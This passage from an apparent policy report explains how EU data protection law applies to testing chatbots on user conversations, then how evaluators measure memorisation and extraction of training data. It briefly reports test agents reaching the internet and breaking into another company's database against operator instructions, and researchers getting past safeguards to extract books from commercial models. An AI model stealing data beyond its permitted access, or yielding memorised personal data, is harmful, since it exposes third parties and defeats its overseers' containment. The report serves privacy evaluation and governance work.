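The parties should settle these roles before anyone copies the data. Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's environment that had internet access without either side knowing. A contract that names who checks the network would make it harder for each side to assume the other had checked, though it would not prevent every such mistake.

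### Legitimate interests

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. A private provider would most likely choose legitimate interests, which allows processing that serves a real need of the provider or someone else, unless the interests and rights of the people whose data is used outweigh that need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how to apply this basis to AI models. The provider has to pass a three-step test and document its reasoning.

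The first step is to identify a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, precisely worded and real rather than speculative. "Improving our AI" is probably too vague. "Estimating how often this model gives harmful replies in ordinary conversations, before we release it" is much better. The EDPB's examples of legitimate interests include developing a chatbot and improving threat detection. They don't include safety testing, but if a company has a legitimate interest in developing a chatbot, it probably also has one in checking it.

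The second step is **necessity**. The test must serve the stated interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve that interest. The EDPB considers alternatives that would work "just as effectively", but it also quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court, who argued in a 2008 case that an alternative need only "perform adequately".

The difference between these standards could decide the worked case. In the replay study by Williams and colleagues, recent private conversations gave more accurate forecasts than public ones, but public ones may be adequate. The provider should run the test on public conversations first and record any decisions it still cannot make. If there are none, it will struggle to show that it needs its users' private messages.

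In the **third step**, the provider weighs its interest against those of the people in the conversations. In its favour, the provider has a direct relationship with its users, it makes no decisions about them in the test, and they benefit if the chatbot becomes safer. On the other side, people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the provider's staff may read the transcripts.

Users' reasonable expectations matter a great deal here. The EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people expected a particular use. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, especially those of children, because Meta's processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. A single test on 10,000 conversations involves far less processing, but the provider should still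 leave out children's accounts.

If the balance is against the provider, the provider can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, letting people opt out without giving a reason, and waiting between assembling a dataset and using it so that people have time to object. The provider can also publish its assessment. These measures count as additional safeguards only if the GDPR does not already require them.

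With such safeguards, the provider has a good case for using the conversations that do not mention health or other sensitive matters. The case is weaker if the provider wants to keep the transcripts indefinitely or use them later for an unrelated test.

Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests as a legal basis when they carry out their official tasks. A government institute would normally use the legal basis for tasks in the public interest, which must rest on EU or national law.

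### Can the duty to evaluate be the legal basis?

The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), EU or national law must set the basis and purpose of this processing. That law must also serve a public interest objective and be proportionate. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this requirement is specific enough to provide that basis.

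There is a credible argument that Article 55 of the AI Act can be a legal basis. It gives the purpose, which is to identify and reduce systemic risks. Article 6(3) of the GDPR says that a law *may* specify the types of data or how long to keep them, so a law that leaves these out can still qualify. The EDPB takes a similar view of Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, which requires platforms to protect minors. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that this duty can be a legal basis if the platform shows that its processing is necessary and proportionate. Like Article 55, the main duty in Article 28 leaves the choice of method largely to the company.

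The argument against starts from that freedom of choice. Article 55 does not mention personal data, and a provider can often comply with invented or public conversations, in which case it would be hard to show that these 10,000 conversations are *necessary* for compliance. Elsewhere, the AI Act explicitly permits the use of personal data for detecting bias and for certain projects in regulatory sandboxes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 2(7) to say that, apart from these two provisions, the Act does not affect the GDPR. This suggests that the lawmakers did not intend Article 55 as a third, unstated permission. But it is not conclusive, because the legal-obligation basis is itself part of the GDPR.

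The Code of Practice is more specific than Article 55, but its extra commitments are voluntary. The guidelines on the DSA make a similar distinction. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to its public consultation welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests may cover a platform's voluntary investigations into illegal content.

The better view is that the duty to evaluate can be a legal basis only if the provider shows that it cannot evaluate the model adequately without personal data. The worked case probably does not meet this standard. The provider should instead rely on legitimate interests and cite the duty as evidence that its interest is important. Users would then have a right to object to the processing, which they do not have when the basis is a legal obligation.

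### Consent, compatible reuse and research

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A chatbot setting that lets the company use conversations to "improve the model" does not meet this standard if it is switched on by default, because leaving a setting unchanged is not consent. The setting is still useful in the balancing test because it lets people refuse. Consent also covers only the data of the person who gives it, so the user who described their mother's dementia cannot consent to the use of her data.

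For a small test, the provider could explain exactly what the test involves and invite, say, 2,000 users to volunteer a conversation each. The volunteers may differ from other users, however. For instance, people who discuss embarrassing subjects are probably less likely to donate.

The provider must also consider its original purpose for collecting the conversations. The GDPR generally allows reuse for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles* reports that, in the Digi case, the Court held that this rule does not necessarily prevent a company from creating a database to find and correct errors. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's analysis, explains that Digi's tests served the original purpose because the company needed to be able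 to access and use subscriber data to perform its contracts.

The GDPR's criteria for compatibility include the link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Using a chatbot's conversations to test whether its next version gives harmful replies is fairly close to the original purpose of providing the chatbot, but using them to test whether the model can plan a cyberattack is not. Digi's case does not support every test of a new product, because Digi was correcting errors in a service that its customers already used.

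The GDPR has more generous rules for scientific research. It treats further use of data for research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards, allows longer storage, and limits some individual rights. Its recitals describe research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A study with a published method, ethical review and results that others can check has a good claim to be research, and a stronger one than a routine test that a company runs before each release, even if the company's staff are scientists. Research still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

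### Conversations that mention health

To use the 700 conversations that mention health, the provider needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. The likely candidates are explicit consent, a law that permits the use for a substantial public interest, and research under EU or national law. Germany, for example, lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if the use is necessary and their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions, and the exception for information that people have made public does not cover what users typed into a private chat.

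The provider faces this problem even though 93% of its conversations are harmless. Under the Court's Meta judgment, when data are collected together and sensitive items cannot be separated from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

The provider can filter the stored conversations before the test and copy only those that pass. But a filter that catches 95% of the 700 sensitive conversations still misses 35. It might miss a question about insulin doses that never mentions diabetes, for example. The filter also has to process all 700 to find out what they contain.

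It is uncertain how much sensitive data a regulator would tolerate. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, deal with a related problem, since a company that collects text from millions of websites will inevitably collect some sensitive data. According to the certification scheme Europrivacy, the EDPB discusses Court reasoning that considers a company's "responsibilities, powers, and capabilities" and expects measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data. But it emphasises that there is no general exemption from Article 9. A provider has much more control over its own stored conversations than a company has over the web, so it would probably have to do more to remove sensitive data.

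The safest approach is to replace the health conversations that the filter finds with invented ones. Losing the real conversations is a serious drawback, because bad health advice is among the most harmful things a chatbot can produce. If invented conversations are not good enough, the provider can ask volunteers for explicit consent and remove details about anyone else they mention.

### The exception for detecting bias

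Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to providers of AI models generally, and it also covers organisations that use the models. The permission applies only to biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and it creates no duty to look for them.

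A provider has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
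- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Under this exception, the provider in the worked case could use some of the 700 conversations to check whether the model gives worse answers to people who mention a disability, but not to measure how often it gives bad advice to users in general.

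Because the exception bans access by other parties, an independent institute could not receive the data for an outside evaluation. It is less clear whether a hired processor, such as a cloud company, is an "other party". The GDPR's term, "third party", excludes processors, but Article 4a uses different words. Until a court or regulator decides, the provider should run this kind of test with its own staff on its own machines. A sealed environment is especially suitable because it helps to meet several of the exception's conditions.

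### Pseudonymised data in an evaluator's hands

If the provider replaces each user's account details with a code, keeps the key, and gives the conversations to an outside evaluator, the conversations are still personal data for the provider. The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB, 2025) determines how to treat them once the evaluator has them.

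The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it took action on the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on possible compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. It then sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte through a secure server. Only the SRB could use the codes to find out who had written each comment. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

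The Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so there is no need to examine its content or effects. Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anybody. But the duty to inform people depends on what the controller could identify when it collected the data, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The judgment interprets the data protection rules for EU institutions, which the courts read in the same way as the GDPR.

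The evaluator may therefore be outside the GDPR while the provider is still bound by it, but only if the evaluator cannot identify people by any means it is reasonably likely to use. According to the excerpts on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the data stays personal if the recipient could reasonably link it to someone, for example by comparing it with other data.

Chatbot conversations are much harder to disguise than the comments in the SRB's case. The SRB's form had seven questions with limited space for answers, and the agency filtered and grouped the comments and removed duplicates before sending them. A long conversation may contain a name, an employer and a street. Even without these, a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify someone. An evaluator that receives whole conversations should generally treat them as personal data.

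Isolation can help the evaluator's argument only to a limited extent. The evaluator's staff are less likely to search for the people online if they can see the text only inside a sealed environment, cannot copy it out and have promised not to identify anyone. But the legal test covers everything the evaluator could reasonably do, including outside the sandbox. Giving a test agent internet access weakens the argument considerably, because the agent could run such searches itself.

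The provider must tell users which recipients, or kinds of recipient, will get their data, whatever the evaluator's position. It should also handle users' requests for access or deletion. The law firm Garrigues points out that people may also send these requests to the recipient, which may be unable to respond if it cannot tell whose data it holds.

### How much data, and for how long?

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits the provider to the data that the test needs. It should be able to explain why it chose 10,000 conversations rather than 2,500. If a share r of replies is harmful, the approximate 95% margin of error from n conversations is

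margin = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

If 1% of replies are harmful, testing 10,000 conversations gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, and testing 2,500 gives about 0.4. A provider that would delay the release only if the rate exceeded 2% could therefore use 2,500 conversations and leave out the other 7,500. It would have a stronger reason to use all 10,000 if it wanted to compare several rare kinds of harm.

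The EDPB's draft on web scraping recommends considering synthetic data before collecting personal data, and then replacing or pseudonymising any that is collected where possible. The same approach suits a test. Fake names should not change how a model answers most questions, so the provider can usually use them throughout. The provider should check that each person keeps the same fake name within a conversation, since a change could confuse the model.

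Digi still had its test database about 17 months after the fault it was meant to help correct. Bird & Bird notes that processing can start out lawful and become unlawful over time. The provider should therefore delete the copied conversations soon after it has checked the results. Signatories of the Code of Practice keep descriptions of evaluations for ten years, but these do not have to include all the conversations. The provider needs to decide separately about the few samples that go into the Model Report.

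### Impact assessment, rights and transfers

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The EU authorities' criteria include sensitive data, large-scale processing and new technology, and processing that meets two of them usually requires an assessment. The worked case meets at least two if any health conversations remain in the data. The assessment describes the test, explains why the data is necessary, and lists the risks and safeguards. The risks should include a sandbox failure. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, the provider must consult its data protection authority before starting the test.

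People also keep their rights while their data is in the sandbox. The provider must tell them about the test if its earlier notice did not cover this purpose. They can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. If someone objects to processing based on legitimate interests, the provider must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

These rights affect how the provider should build the test. If the provider destroys the key that links codes to accounts on the first day, it may be unable to find the conversations of a person who objects, but keeping the key makes people in the data easier to identify. A reasonable solution is to announce the test, keep the key apart from the sandbox for perhaps 30 days, remove the conversations of anyone who objects, and then destroy the key.

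Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) requires additional protection. The European Commission may have decided that the destination protects data adequately. If not, the parties can sign the Commission's standard contract clauses and assess the risks in the destination country. A transfer can take place even if the data stays on a server in the EU. If a testing company in India logs in to a sealed server in Frankfurt and reads the conversations, the provider has made them available abroad. The provider can avoid this by having the outside evaluator work in Frankfurt.

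### What isolation changes

A sealed environment helps most with the GDPR's requirement that security be appropriate to the risk. It can also improve the provider's position in the balancing test, because the EDPB takes technical measures into account when it considers how likely harm is. But if the data is so sensitive that the GDPR already requires a sealed environment, that environment is part of the legal minimum, and the provider should not count it again as an additional safeguard.

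| Legal question | Effect of a sealed environment |
|---|---|
| Is the copy processing? | None |
| Does the provider need a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception for sensitive data? | None; it needs both |
| Is the data secure enough? | Large, if the isolation works |
| Do people's interests outweigh the provider's? | Some, because leaks and misuse are less likely |
| How likely is a breach? | Lower for leaks to outsiders, but staff can still misuse the data |
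| Does the test use too much data or keep it too long? | None |
| Must the provider inform people and respect objections? | None |
| Is there a transfer abroad? | None, if someone abroad can log in |

Running a test in a sealed environment does not make an unlawful choice of data lawful. If a provider uses data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to delete the dataset. The EDPB says an authority may even order a provider to delete a model that was trained unlawfully. Such an order would be much harder to justify after an unlawful test, because a model does not normally learn from the conversations it reads during a test unless the provider later trains it on the transcripts.

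### When a test reaches outsiders' data

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If an agent in the worked case sends some of the 10,000 conversations to an outside website, the provider has suffered a breach. The provider must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the provider must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A hired testing company that discovers the leak must tell the provider without undue delay.

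The duties are different if the agent breaks into another company's database. That company is the controller of the data, so it has to notify the authority and, if necessary, its customers. But it may not know about the break-in, as happened in Anthropic's incidents. Its 72-hour deadline for notifying the authority starts only when it learns of the break-in. It may first learn of it from the provider, in which case a delay by the provider also delays the warning to the people affected.

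The GDPR's duty to report a breach, in Article 33, applies to the controller of the data, so it does not clearly require the provider to report a breach of somebody else's database. The AI Act or national law may require a report. If the agent downloaded customer records, the provider now has a copy in its transcripts and decides what happens to it, which may make the provider a controller too. It needs a legal basis for keeping the records even briefly. Investigating the attack and warning the victim would be a strong legitimate interest, but using the records to improve the next test would not.

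It is less clear whether the provider was the controller when the agent took the records. The provider did not choose that purpose and may have forbidden it, but it chose to run the agent, gave it the tools and was responsible for containing it. A regulator could also treat poor containment as a failure to protect personal data in the provider's own test. No EU court appears to have ruled on an autonomous agent that stole data against its operator's instructions.

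In practice, the provider should stop the agent, preserve the evidence under restricted access and contact the victim the same day. It should tell the victim which records the agent reached and when, so that the victim can assess the risk. It should also ask the victim for instructions before deleting its copy of the data, which may be the only complete record of what the agent took.

### Proposed changes to EU law

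The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would confirm that legitimate interests can cover the development and operation of AI, subject to conditions. It would also create an exemption for sensitive data that remains in AI development or operation despite efforts to avoid it, which the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* call "residual" data. This exemption could help with the 35 health conversations that the filter missed. The proposal would also limit breach notifications to high-risk cases and extend the deadline to 96 hours.

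The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that they added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation and want to streamline AI training. The campaign group noyb calls the result "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI companies. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so a provider planning a test now should follow the current rules.

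The EDPB and the Commission are also writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported in March that the guidelines would not wait for legislative amendments. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* expected a first draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. No draft appears to have been published by early December. Guidance on whether Article 55 can be a legal basis would be particularly useful, because providers now have to decide this themselves. The EDPB has also put its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for consultation, and these guidelines may affect how evaluators prepare conversations.

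### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR's main structure after leaving the EU, so the worked case would go through similar steps there. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that scientific research can be commercial, which may help a company that runs a genuine study, though not every product test. Under the UK regulator's guidance, data can be effectively anonymous in the hands of a recipient that cannot identify anyone. Osborne Clarke notes that the guidance does not explicitly state whether the sender must still tell people about the recipient, as the EU court now requires. The AI Act's bias exception is not part of UK law, so a provider in the UK would need a condition in domestic legislation.

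US law has no direct equivalent of the GDPR's requirement for a legal basis, and a mix of federal and state laws applies instead. The health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not what a person tells a general chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a provider that tested a model on conversations it had promised not to reuse would run a serious risk of enforcement. California and other states give residents rights over their data, and Washington State has a separate law on consumer health data. Every state also has a breach notification law, with its own definitions and deadlines.

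## How do tests find text and personal data a model has memorised?

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, encode the passage closely enough for someone to recover it. The usual test gives the model the opening of a real document and measures how likely the model is to continue it word for word. This kind of test requires protected data because evaluators need the original document to recognise a match. For example, they need a novel's text to check whether a model can recite it, or a patient's record to check whether the model reveals the diagnosis.

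Researchers call it extraction when memorised text appears in a model's output. A model can also memorise a passage that it almost never produces, so evaluators can't find all memorised text by reading outputs. They need a legal basis to hold any personal records they use for comparison. Whether memorised text inside a model is itself a copy is a separate question under copyright law.

### The probability of an exact copy

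A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are about 37 words. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

In the standard test, evaluators take 100 tokens from a document and give the model the first 50. They then calculate the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

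Each term is the probability of the correct token, given everything before it. Evaluators who can read these probabilities only need to run the passage through the model once, without generating any text.

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, the chance p of copying a 50-token passage exactly in one attempt is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so seven attempts give a chance of about 96%. If each correct token had a probability of 0.90 instead, p would be only about 0.5%, and it would take about 580 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

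A version of the test that needs less computation has the model pick the most likely token at every step and checks whether the result matches the original. This can miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early version of Meta's Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage exactly, but its most likely continuation was slightly different, so this test would have found no match.

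### Near-matches

A copy with one changed word can harm an author or expose a patient nearly as much as an exact copy. Evaluators therefore also count near-matches, often using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They might accept up to five such changes in 50 tokens. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact continuation and two near-matches together had a probability of about 36%.

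Cooper and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They found that 2.57% of the passages were extractable if they counted near-matches, but only 1.42% if they required exact copies. For some passages, in various models, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-match was over 85%.

Estimating the risk that a model will produce a near-match of a passage takes a lot of computation because a passage has an enormous number of slight variations. A reliable estimate can take about 100,000 generated samples per passage. One search method needs about as much computation as generating 20 samples, but it gives only a lower bound on the risk.

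How much a model's output can differ from the original and still count as memorised depends on the material. A changed comma hardly matters in a novel, but a telephone number with one changed digit is a different number.

### Ruling out guesses

A model can also produce the right words because they are easy to predict. To allow for this, evaluators run the same test on control passages, which resemble the originals but cannot have been in the training data.

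In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its training. The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be guessing. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so the matches were fewer but much better evidence of memorisation.

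The researchers also turn the comparison into a formal test. If k of N controls score at least as high as the passage in question, then

p-value = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

For example, if 4 of 999 controls score at least as high, the p-value is 0.5%. An evaluator who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 0.5% or lower will wrongly flag at most 0.5% of passages that the model never saw, if the controls are a good match. With only 99 controls, the p-value cannot be lower than 1%, so stricter tests need more controls.

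Controls also reveal prompts that supply the answer themselves. A model asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it has seen the sentence before. A subtler method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, it found a prompt for a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model may well have memorised. It also found one for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

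The 2026 study *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the study counted matches as short as five words and used prompts containing detailed summaries of the passages. The study also generated 100 replies per excerpt, or about 100 times as much text as the book itself, and reported no controls. Cooper accepts that some of the matches were genuine, including runs of hundreds of words, and finds it plausible that the models had memorised a great deal, but argues that the 85–90% figure does not measure how much. Repeating the procedure on books published after the models' training would help to settle the matter.

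The 50-token standard suits books better than personal data. A telephone number is much shorter, but a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance, so a correct number is strong evidence of memorisation. A correct diagnosis of high blood pressure for a man of 75 is weaker evidence because it is easy to guess. Evaluators therefore need to compare results with control records of similar patients that were not in the model's training data, which means collecting more health data or inventing convincing records.

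### Tests on whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They tested a passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

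The results varied widely between books and models. The table shows the share of each book covered by continuations with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% or higher | 10% or higher | 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
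| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A provider that tested only a random sample could truthfully report a low rate and miss a book memorised almost in full. The researchers generated a nearly complete copy of the *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words.

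Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, served as a control. It could continue only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the Bible. In four books published after Llama's training, the test found only standard copyright notices and popular quotations.

The July 2026 study then compared how much of a book Llama 3.1 70B had memorised with how much anyone could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text passed the test for memorisation, which used a recent book by the same author as a control. Only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the strictest threshold, the least likely passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

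Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their providers usually hide the token probabilities and add safeguards. Evaluators have to generate text and compare it with the book. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models this way on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and appeared in the same order.

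Researchers recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1 but not for the other two. Most of their experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and the models are now more than a year old. But the results show that safeguards on a released product did not reliably prevent extraction.

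Much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams that include Cooper. The controls make it fairly convincing, but tests by unconnected groups would strengthen it.

### Was a record in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, even if the model cannot reproduce that record. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

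The simplest method measures how well the model predicts a record and flags the record as training data if the score passes a threshold. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) defines the true positive rate of such a test as the share of training records it flags, and the false positive rate as the share of other records it flags. A looser threshold usually raises both rates.

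An average score can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary tests. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, so its average accuracy is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05%

A test that guesses whether a person's data was in the training set can expose some people with certainty even if its average accuracy is close to chance. For example, one test might identify 100 of 100,000 people with certainty and guess at random for the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

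A low false positive rate is especially important when few of the tested records were in the training data. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records were in the training data, and a test has a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 50 training records and 990 others, so about 95% of its flags will be wrong. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only 99 records.

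Carlini and colleagues also developed a stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). Evaluators train many similar models, some with a given record and some without, and check which group the tested model resembles more closely. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a March 2026 re-test, found that LiRA's precision fell substantially on models trained in ways that limited overfitting. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, which could help an auditor choose which ones to examine.

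Because training hundreds of copies of a large model would be far too expensive, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 smaller ones, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured an attack's success as the chance that it scores a random training record higher than a random record that was not in the training data. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under typical training conditions, the LiRA attack stayed below 0.7. For one model, ten passes over the same data raised the result to about 0.8.

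Results for individual records were unstable, and many could change with the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA most strongly identified as training data, 713 were. The researchers could not extract any of these 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Some earlier studies of language models reported better results, but they compared text from before and after the end of training. A test can do well there just by recognising newer topics. The Wikipedia controls for extraction could have the same flaw, although a change of topic is unlikely to explain a model reproducing 50 tokens of an old article exactly.

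### Planted codes

A provider can test for memorisation without real personal data by planting invented strings, called canaries, in the training material. For example, it might add the sentence "The access code for the blue cabinet is 482913" and later check whether the model favours that number over others. The provider has to plant canaries before training, unlike the invented people that evaluators add to a test to detect leaks.

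The evaluators rank every possible code by how likely the model thinks it is. If the true code has rank r among N possible codes, its exposure is

exposure = log₂N − log₂r

If there are a million possible six-digit codes, a true code ranked first has an exposure of about 20, and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 10. A code that was not in the training data would have only a 0.1% chance of ranking in the top 1,000, so a rank of 1,000th is good evidence of memorisation even if the model never writes the code.

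*The Secret Sharer*, a 2018 paper that used this measure, planted codes in a text dataset and varied how often they appeared. With about a billion possible codes, extraction quickly went from impossible to possible at an exposure of about 30, where the true code ranks first. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 study, used planted codes to test fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). It could detect slight memorisation that did not appear in generated text. It also warns that exposure is not the probability of recovery, since a code can rank first without the model producing it.

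Planted codes work best for comparing training methods. A provider could plant some codes once and others a hundred times to find out how much repetition affects memorisation. But the codes do not show whether the model memorised a particular patient's record, and an outside evaluator cannot plant them once the model has been trained.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

These tests matter legally because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and that storing parameters rather than records is not enough to make it so. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is not anonymous.

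For any other model trained on personal data, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be "insignificant". The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or by accident, must also be insignificant. The assessment considers all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only employees can reach.

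The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a low average rate of reproduction is not enough. A provider whose model reproduces only 0.01% of records could still fail because those records include one woman's medical history.

The Opinion names several tests as possible evidence:

- **Membership inference** checks whether a record was in the training data.
- **Attribute inference** tries to deduce an unknown detail about a person, such as an illness.
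- **Regurgitation** tests check whether outputs repeat the training data.
- **Exfiltration** tests try to get data out of the model.
- **Model inversion and reconstruction** work backwards from the model to recover its training data or an approximation of it.

Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covers. The authorities should therefore also check how the provider built the model, including whether it filtered out personal data and used methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. An output filter may make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but it does not protect against someone with direct access to the model's parameters.

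The provider's documentation should record who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, as well as the results. The Opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant", so a provider cannot prove anonymity with a single score and needs good evidence from both testing and design.

### What a negative result proves

A negative result shows that a particular method did not find memorised data within a particular number of attempts, but another method may still find it. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. A provider that tested only with 50-token openings would have greatly underestimated how much the model had memorised.

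A negative result from one kind of test does not make other kinds unnecessary. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, an extraction test would have missed all 713 records that membership inference correctly flagged. A model's refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion, so evaluators should switch off output filters, as in other capability tests.

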